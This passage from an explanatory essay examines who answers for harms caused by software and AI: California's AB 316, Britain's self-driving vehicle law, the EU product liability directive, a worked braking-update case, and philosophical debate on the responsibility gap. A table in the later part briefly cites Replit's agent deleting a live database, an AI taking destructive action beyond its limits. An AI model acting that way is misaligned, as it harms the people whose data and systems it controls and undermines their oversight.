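Under AB 316, the person suing still has to establish negligence, a defective product or some other ground for liability. The defendant can still argue that the AI did not cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that somebody else was partly at fault. "Nobody could have foreseen it" is close to "the AI did it by itself", so lawyers will probably argue about how to separate the two. A company can fairly say that a particular failure was unforeseeable, but it needs evidence about that failure beyond the fact that a model made the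 choice.

The law may change few verdicts, because courts have never treated software as a person who could take the blame. It is more useful when several companies are involved. Neither the customer who used the agent nor the company that trained the model can blame the agent's autonomy, so they have to argue about what each of them did.

### Who answers for a car without a driver

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 goes further. Before a car may legally drive itself, the government must authorise it, and a company must agree to answer for how it drives. This company, which the Act calls the *authorised self-driving entity*, will often be the manufacturer or the software developer. The safety principles for authorisation must aim for cars to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", a higher standard than the average driver.

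The person in the driving seat becomes a *user-in-charge*. While the car drives itself, that person is not guilty of offences that arise from how it drives, such as speeding or careless driving, but remains responsible for things like insurance. They must take over if the car signals them to, and they lose their immunity once the time allowed for this runs out. If a car has no user-in-charge, a licensed operator must supervise the journey.

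Regulators can fine the company, order it to correct a fault, or suspend its authorisation, but the driver's criminal liability does not simply pass to it. If the company withholds safety information or gives false information, it and a responsible manager can face criminal charges, with heavier penalties if someone dies or is seriously injured. These offences cover the kind of conduct alleged against Boeing more directly than they cover bad code. The Act also makes it an offence to advertise a car in a way that could confuse people about whether it can drive itself.

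The immunity would not have helped Vasquez or McGee, because their cars needed constant supervision and could not have qualified. This limit is sensible, but it leaves the moral crumple zone in place for every driver-assistance system that needs such supervision. In 2025 the government set a target of bringing the whole scheme into force in the second half of 2027.

California has approached the problem through traffic enforcement. In September 2025, police in San Bruno stopped a Waymo for an illegal U-turn but had no driver to ticket. Officers can now issue the company a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" under a 2024 state law, AB 1777, and rules the DMV adopted in April 2026. The company must report the notice to the DMV within 72 hours. The notice carries no set fine, but the DMV can use it when deciding whether to restrict the company's permit, which could matter much more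 to a fleet company than a few hundred dollars. A record of these notices can also help identify software faults, because 50 identical notices from different cities probably have the same cause, whereas speeding tickets given to 50 human drivers usually don't.

### One braking update under three laws

Suppose a carmaker updates 200,000 cars that can drive themselves on motorways so that they brake sooner for debris. A few weeks later one of them, driving itself, brakes hard under an empty steel bridge. A motorcyclist hits it from behind and breaks her leg. Her losses come to 100,000 in the local currency, and the court puts a fifth of the blame on her because she was following too closely. The car's log contains the entry "obstacle ahead".

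If she sues the carmaker for negligence in England, the log is her first problem. The presumption that computers work applies in civil cases too, as Kidron told the Lords in Hansard's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL]*. The court will therefore start by assuming there was an obstacle, unless she has evidence such as a helmet-camera recording of an empty road. She must then prove that the carmaker was careless. If its records show that its engineers tested the update with debris but did not repeat their earlier tests with bridges, she should win £80,000, because any competent engineer would have known that a more sensitive system might brake for a bridge. If they did repeat those tests, and the fault appears only when the steel is wet and the radar meets it at an unusual angle, she will probably lose. The Consumer Protection Act may not help her either, because the carmaker can reply that the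 defect did not exist when it sold the car.

If the accident happens in an EU country that has adopted the directive, and the carmaker put the car on the market in 2027, she does not have to prove carelessness. Her recording and medical records make the claim plausible, so the court can order the carmaker to hand over the sensor data, the test results and a description of what the update changed. If the carmaker refuses, the court presumes a defect. Even if it complies, the court may presume one because braking hard for nothing on a motorway looks like an obvious malfunction. The court can also presume the causal link, since a rear collision is a typical result of sudden braking. The carmaker can try to prove that there was debris on the road, or that nobody could have discovered the defect. The second argument is weak because engineers already know that radar can mistake bridges for obstacles.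 She receives €80,000 even if the engineers were careful.

In Britain, once the 2024 Act is fully in force, she could instead claim from the car's insurer under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, which the 2024 Act amends. She has to show that an authorised, insured car caused the accident while driving itself, but she does not need to show a defect or explain the bug. The insurer pays her £80,000 and can then try to recover the money from the carmaker. She does not have to wait while the two companies, which have lawyers and engineers, argue about the software. The regulator can also investigate the authorised company and order it to withdraw the update. The person in the driving seat is not guilty of careless driving.

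| | Negligence in England | EU directive | UK Acts of 2018 and 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Carmaker | Carmaker | Insurer, which may recover from the carmaker |
| What the motorcyclist must prove | Carelessness, injury and causation | Defect, injury and causation, with help from presumptions | That the car was driving itself and caused her injury |
| What the defendant can prove in reply | That it took reasonable care | That there was no defect, or nobody could have discovered it | That the car did not cause the accident |
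| Result if careful engineers missed the bug | Probably nothing | €80,000 | £80,000 |

In all three cases, the motorcyclist's own share of the fault reduces her award. In California, AB 316 would stop the carmaker from arguing that the car had decided to brake by itself, but she would still need to prove a defect or carelessness.

### Objections about cost and innovation

Industry groups objected to much of the EU directive during negotiations. They argued that the rule for technically complex products comes close to reversing the burden of proof, because nearly all modern software is complex. They also worried that disclosure would expose trade secrets and encourage speculative lawsuits, and that small developers would struggle to buy insurance. Some of these arguments seem to have persuaded the European Commission, which in 2025 withdrew a separate proposal that would have made it easier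 to sue for negligence over AI.

The concern about complexity is partly justified, because companies cannot predict what judges will count as "excessive" difficulty. But the claimant must still show that a defect is likely, and the company has the logs and engineers to respond. On cost, the injuries are expensive whoever pays for them. If the braking update injured ten people as badly as the motorcyclist, their losses would total £1 million. The carmaker can cover that by adding £5 to the price of each of the 200,000 cars; otherwise, each injured person bears £100,000.

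Small developers have a stronger complaint, because a single serious injury could bankrupt them. The directive partly addresses this by letting a small software company and the manufacturer that uses its code agree that the manufacturer won't try to recover compensation from the software company. The injured person can still claim against either of them.

Liability for updates could also make companies reluctant to issue them. An engineer who finds a minor flaw might leave it alone because changing the code creates a new risk of being sued. The directive reduces this reluctance by also making manufacturers liable for failing to supply safety updates. But companies would still have a reason to hold back improvements that are useful but not necessary for safety, such as smoother braking. Some hesitation about those may be useful. Waymo's August 2025 update was meant to improve its predictions,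 but it led to cars driving past school buses.

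## Inevitable bugs, many hands and the responsibility gap

A court can make a carmaker pay for a bad update without deciding that anyone at the company deserves blame. People hurt by software often also want to know whether someone was to blame. In her 1996 essay *Accountability in a Computerized Society*, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum warned that they were becoming less likely to find out, and described four barriers to holding anyone accountable when software does harm. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022), which Nissenbaum wrote with Cooper, Laufer and others, extended her argument to machine learning.

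### Four barriers to accountability

Nissenbaum took her idea of blame from the philosopher Joel Feinberg. On this view, a person is to blame for a harm if their action was faulty and caused the harm. Computers make both conditions harder to check.

The problem of *many hands* makes the cause of a failure hard to find, because several teams write a program, often using code from other companies, and it runs alongside hardware and software that none of them made. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* adds that the person who made the mistake is usually not the one whose action set off the harm. In Tyler, the operator turned on the Therac-25's beam, but the faulty code had been written years earlier.

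*Bugs* obscure who is at fault, because people treat them as unavoidable. *The computer as scapegoat* is the habit of blaming the machine instead of looking for a human cause. Nissenbaum compared this to blaming the bullet in a shooting, since a bullet can cause a death but cannot intend one. Companies also claim full property rights over their software while using licence terms to disclaim responsibility for the damage it does, which she calls *ownership without liability*. The new EU directive on defective products limits their ability to do this for the injuries it covers.

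Nissenbaum's proposed remedies included an explicit standard of care for software and strict liability for the harm it does. She also wanted people to assume that somebody is accountable for a malfunction unless careful inquiry shows it was nobody's fault. That assumption is useful for deciding how long to keep investigating, but it would be a bad way to decide whom to punish, because an investigator who has to name somebody may pick the nearest person, who becomes what Elish calls a moral crumple zone. The journal followed the essay with four pages of comments, Szolovits's *Sources of error and accountability in computer systems* (1996).

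### Why "there are always bugs" is a poor excuse

Developers are right that large programs nearly always contain bugs. Leveson and Turner accept that good engineering practice will not prevent every software error, but they call such practice the minimum that anyone should require. The fact that some bugs will remain does not mean that nobody could have prevented a particular one.

Suppose a program starts with 500 bugs, and each review finds nine-tenths of the remaining bugs. One review leaves 50 bugs and a second leaves five. After a third, there is about a 40 per cent chance that at least one remains. Real reviewers tend to overlook the same things, so later reviews would find a smaller share. A developer who did two reviews and one who did none can both truthfully say that software always has bugs, so the claim is not evidence that either was careful. An investigator has to ask how a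 particular bug got through and how much effort it would have taken to find it.

Some bugs are so well known that programmers can hardly excuse them as inevitable. When someone presses a button on an electronic device, the metal contacts may bounce about 100 times in a millisecond before they settle. An article from BCS, the British professional body for computing, calls this a standard problem that either electronics or software can solve. If the programmer gets it wrong, a nurse who presses 5 once could set a medical device to 55. Gresham College's *Computer Bugs in Hospitals* (2018) argues that hospital bugs like this are avoidable because there is a growing science of preventing and managing them.

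The nurse may also have trouble proving what happened. *Reducing number entry errors* shows that some systems keep logs that look like a record of what the user typed but are too unreliable to assign blame. She would be in much the same position as the subpostmistress at Dalmellington, whose computer recorded cash that had never arrived.

Which bugs count as unavoidable also changes. Cooper and colleagues point out that a new debugging tool can make an error once considered "inevitable" count as sloppy. Abramson and Pike (2012), in *When Formal Systems Kill*, ask when it becomes a moral obligation to use formal methods, which check software by mathematical proof. A reasonable answer would depend on the danger and the cost, so the obligation would apply to a flight-control computer long before it applied to a video game.

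*Opening the sources of accountability*, an essay on open-source software in the journal *First Monday*, separates bugs where the correct behaviour was clear, such as bad handling of memory, from those where the designers' model of the world was incomplete. Its example of the second kind is an American missile-warning system that mistook radar reflections from the rising moon for a Soviet attack. The essay argues that designers should be held less accountable for such bugs, because they would never finish if they tried to allow for everything.

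That is fair to designers who face something truly unfamiliar, but the distinction is too broad. Ariane 5's overflow came from an incomplete model of the world, but the partners had the trajectory it lacked. The moon was also familiar, although the engineers may not have expected an echo from so far away. Whether somebody should have known is a better test of responsibility than the kind of bug.

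### Knowing that bugs remain

A developer who says that bugs are inevitable admits to foreseeing them. This creates a duty to limit the damage, which the developer can do without knowing what the bugs are. Suppose a machine's software gives a dangerous command once in 1,000 years of operation, and a separate interlock fails to stop such a command one time in 100. The danger then reaches a patient about once in 100,000 years, whichever bug caused the command. The pulse monitor that AECL eventually added to the Therac-25 was an interlock of this kind.

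Inevitable bugs are therefore a reason to fit interlocks, keep backups and pass on warnings quickly. AECL could not reasonably have argued that bugs are inevitable to defend a machine from which it had removed the interlocks. But if a developer has taken every reasonable precaution and a rare bug still injures someone, perhaps nobody is to blame.

The *First Monday* essay objects to strict liability, Nissenbaum's other remedy, because it could discourage people from writing safety-critical software. The essay says nobody will ever know how many lives computer-controlled radiotherapy machines saved while they were still "unsafe". But the Therac-20 treated patients with its interlocks in place, so saving those lives did not require leaving out the interlocks.

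### The barriers after machine learning

According to Cooper and colleagues, machine learning raises all four barriers. One group chooses the data, another trains the model, and a third may adapt it for a use its makers never considered. Many companies start from a model someone else trained, which many people also helped build. Cooper and colleagues still consider tracing a harm back through these stages a solvable technical problem.

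Errors are also easier to excuse, because developers expect a trained model to make some. Cooper and colleagues imagine a system that detects tumours with 94 per cent accuracy. If a hospital uses it on 10,000 images, it should get about 600 wrong, and the developer can say of each one that the model is performing as promised. If it actually gets 1,000 wrong, the developer can blame the other 400 on a bug. By using both excuses, the developer avoids answering for any of the 1,000 errors. But people are still responsible for deciding that 94 per cent was good enough and for failing to notice when the accuracy fell.

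Developers can also blame chance for failures. They often shuffle the training examples, and the order can noticeably affect how well a tumour-detection model performs. A developer might call a missed tumour bad luck, even though they could have trained the model several times and checked how much the results varied.

As for ownership, some companies refuse to let independent auditors examine their systems because the systems contain trade secrets. Others blame the user for misusing the product, as Cooper and colleagues say has happened with Tesla's Autopilot.

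Their most encouraging example is unfair discrimination. Many researchers treated it as a defect and developed training methods to reduce it, rather than dismissing it as an unavoidable result of training on historical data. This shows that a profession can stop excusing a defect as inevitable, though not that the methods work well.

### Matthias's argument for a responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias argues in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that with some learning machines nobody is to blame, whereas Nissenbaum thought that somebody usually was but was hard to identify. Traditionally, the operator answers for a machine that works as its manual describes, and the manufacturer answers for one that does not. This arrangement does not cover a machine that rewrites its own rules while in use.

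One of his examples is a lift system that learns the traffic patterns of a tall building. While it is still adjusting, it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the executive misses an important meeting. Another is a robot dog that discovers that galloping saves its battery, then runs into a child. His argument comes down to this:

1. People deserve blame for a harm only if they had enough control over its cause and could have foreseen it.
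2. The makers and operators of a learning machine cannot control or foresee what it will do in a particular case.
3. The machine cannot deserve blame.
4. So when such a machine does harm, nobody deserves blame.

Matthias thinks society must either stop using such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or find a way to deal with the gap.

### What a maker has to foresee

The first premise cannot require people to foresee the exact event, because then the owner of a dog that bites would escape blame too. It also cannot require control at the last moment. A drunk driver may have no real control when a child steps into the road, but people blame the driver for the earlier decision to drink and drive, a form of reasoning philosophers call *tracing*.

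Matthias concedes something similar in a footnote, that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling adaptive lifts without a proper warning. He calls this "a different point", but most of the blame in the accidents described earlier falls on decisions of this sort, such as Uber's removal of the second operator. In another footnote he dismisses statistics because they are no guarantee against a particular error, but a maker can foresee harm without such a guarantee. If it sells a million robot dogs and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of injuring a child in a year, it can expect about ten injuries a year. It cannot predict which children will be injured, but the expected number is reason enough to limit the dogs' speed.

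Tracing responsibility works only if somebody made a choice that was careless at the time, and the further back an investigator goes, the less people could have known about the eventual failure. A worker who labelled photographs of traffic cones for a training set is a poor candidate for blame when a car enters a closed lane three years later.

A user may also have good reason to trust a system. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* describes a manager, Herbert, who rejects a job applicant, April, on a hiring system's recommendation. The system is biased against Black women, but it is accredited, and Herbert justifiably believes that it has no such bias. If he could not inspect its reasoning and had no other warning, he has a good excuse. The people who built and accredited the system would still have to explain how they missed the bias.

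### What a maker can control

The second premise is true of a learning machine's individual actions, but its makers can control many other things. In the lift example, a fixed rule sending the next lift to anyone who had waited five minutes would have been enough. An engineer could write that rule without understanding anything the system had learned.

Matthias also says that human supervision is sometimes impossible "in principle or for economic reasons". These reasons are very different, because a company that finds supervision too expensive has decided to run the machine without it and can be held responsible for that decision.

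Matthias's harder case is a system that diagnoses lung cancer in places with no specialist. Its designers made it very unlikely to miss a cancer by accepting more false alarms. If they warned users about this, nobody seems to deserve blame for a false alarm. But this looks like an ordinary accident that could happen without machine learning. Matthias himself describes a technician on Earth who loses a remotely driven Mars vehicle in a sandstorm, and says that nobody is responsible for that either.

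He also exaggerates how much has changed. He writes that errors in conventional programming "are always errors of the programmer" and that it is always possible to find and fix them. This is the old claim that computers do only what they are told, which failures in conventional machines had already disproved. Ariane 5's guidance units were following their specification when they shut down and caused the loss of the rocket, and a particle may have changed a stored bit on JetBlue flight 1230. Some of today's learned systems are also easier to check than the ones he had in mind, because they stop changing after training, so testers can examine the same model that customers will use.

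### Whether the machine could answer for itself

Few people would reject the third premise for present systems. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) compares an AI system's position in injury law to a dog's, since the law treats both as objects that can cause harm but cannot be liable for it. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) raises concerns about AI agents with no identifiable owner and suggests finding ways to hold either the AI or some entity connected with it accountable.

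A court could perhaps shut such an agent down or seize money it controlled. That might protect or compensate people, but it would not amount to blame unless the agent could understand what it had done wrong. If the agent has an owner, treating the AI as the wrongdoer would also make it easier for the owner to shift blame onto it. California's AB 316 already blocks one version of this defence.

### When a group decides and no member does

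Even if no individual deserves blame, a group might. Suppose a carmaker asks three reviewers about a braking update. It will release the update if a majority thinks the tests were adequate and a majority thinks the sensors are reliable:

| | Tests adequate? | Sensors reliable? | Safe to release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reviewer | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second reviewer | Yes | No | No |
| Third reviewer | No | Yes | No |
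| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The company releases the update, although two of its three reviewers think it is unsafe. If the update causes a crash, each reviewer may have answered the company's questions honestly and with good reason. The company is still responsible for using a procedure in which it never asked them whether the update was safe.

*Higher-Order Responsibility* (2025) cites a result by Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees that, for decisions of this kind, a procedure that avoids both responsibility gaps and fragmented responsibility must be a dictatorship, in which one person determines the outcome. This gives some support to ISO 26262's requirement that a named person approve each car for production, although someone with the power to overrule everyone can also overrule an engineer who is right.

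Holding a company responsible makes sense because it can explain itself, pay and change its procedures. But blaming the company can also let people avoid finding out what went wrong. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher John Ladd warned that collective responsibility may hold back improvement if nobody investigates. Ladd also insisted that one person's responsibility does not cancel another's, so blaming the company need not excuse a manager who ignored a warning.

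### One gap, four gaps or none

Daniel Tigard rejects Matthias's conclusion in his 2021 article "There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap". He argues that the practice of holding people responsible can adapt to new technology. People can demand an explanation, require a repair or insist on better conduct in future, even if nobody deserves punishment. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) contrasts "deflationists", who think existing institutions can cope, with "fatalists" such as Matthias, who think they cannot. Tigard is right that blame is only one of several useful responses. But the practice may not have adapted yet, and people harmed before it does have nobody to answer for the harm.

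Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci think there are four gaps, which *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) summarises in a table. Most of them have appeared in accidents and scandals that involved little or no machine learning:

| Gap | What is missing | A possible example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Anyone who can fairly be blamed | A Waymo's first entry into an unfamiliar road closure, if the company had tested well |
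| Moral accountability | Anyone who can explain a decision to others | Replit's deletion of a live database |
| Public accountability | An explanation to citizens from a public institution | The Post Office's silence about errors in Horizon |
| Active responsibility | Anyone aware, able and motivated enough to prevent harm | Boeing's approval of MCAS by a chief engineer who did not know how it worked |

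Separating these gaps is more useful than treating them as one because their remedies differ. A better explanation of what Replit's agent did would not have kept it away from the database, and naming a safety manager, which might have helped at Uber, would not have explained Horizon to the subpostmasters. *From bad calls to system errors*, a paper on technology in sports refereeing, makes the related point that several people can share responsibility for a decision without difficulty if there is a clear procedure for challenging, explaining and correcting it.

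*AUDITA* (2026) proposes such a procedure for AI agents. Its system would record what authority people gave each agent and what the agent did, so that an investigator could trace a harmful event to its causes. After an incident like the one at Amazon, these records could show who had granted the broad permissions, but not whether granting them was careless, which depends on what an engineer in that position should have known.

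The responsibility gap may be hardest to close in criminal law, because serious crimes usually require intention or recklessness. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) argues that an AI agent could commit a crime for which nobody is responsible, because the law cannot hold the agent responsible and the developer could not predict what it would do. If many agents act together, the problem of many hands arises again. Tracing can help if somebody recklessly gave an agent dangerous powers, but not if everyone involved took sensible precautions.

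Compensation is easier to arrange, although it does not close the other responsibility gaps. Matthias says in a footnote that he will mostly treat moral and legal responsibility together, so he concludes that a manufacturer who cannot be blamed cannot be liable either. Strict liability separates the two by making a manufacturer liable even when it is not to blame. Cooper and colleagues defend it because it moves the cost of bad luck from victims to the people best placed to prevent the harm.

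### Who told the programmer?

People use "the computer only did what it was told" for opposite purposes. One is to blame only the programmer. The computer ethicist Don Gotterbarn wanted people to say "programmer error" instead of "computer error" or "bug", so that programmers would recognise mistakes as their own. This stops people from blaming the machine, but it can make the programmer the scapegoat instead. *A Tech Blame Game*, from the American higher-education organisation NEBHE, observes that finding a single culprit preserves the belief that bad things happen because of reckless individuals.

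People also say that software does only what it is told to shift blame from the machine to the people in charge. In 2020, when the UK cancelled school exams because of the pandemic, an algorithm adjusted many students' grades, and the public blamed the algorithm. An article in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2021) argued that it was almost certainly "doing exactly what it was told", so the people who specified it were responsible. The article is right to look for the people responsible, but they could be anyone from the politicians who set the policy to the programmers who wrote the code.

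Brian Cantwell Smith described such a chain in 1985, in a passage that the *First Monday* essay quotes. The public wants peace, the president takes this to mean a strong defence, and the defence department takes that to mean nuclear weapons. Further down, a technician has to write a program that distinguishes a two-volt signal from a four-volt one. Smith asks whose intention the program has to match to count as correct. If it is the technician's, everyone higher up can say that the program did what the technician told it to do.

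A company can hide its own role behind its programmers' mistakes in this way without lying. In the earlier example of the program with 500 bugs, a manager might cancel the second review to meet a deadline, so that the company releases the program with 50 bugs instead of five. If one of the 50 injures a customer, a programmer wrote it, but the cancelled review would have had a 90 per cent chance of catching it. The manager also decided when to release the program, and someone more senior probably set the budget.

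On a mailing list for historians of computing, a contributor who signs as Paul argues that technology firms and government regulation are usually better targets than individual coders, who do not directly control what a large system does. That seems right as a starting point, but a programmer who skips a routine check, or knows of a danger and keeps quiet, still deserves some of the blame. One who warned the manager in writing and was overruled deserves much less, and the warning is evidence that the company knew. Investigators can find out from the code who wrote a faulty line, but they need emails and meeting records to learn who cancelled a review.
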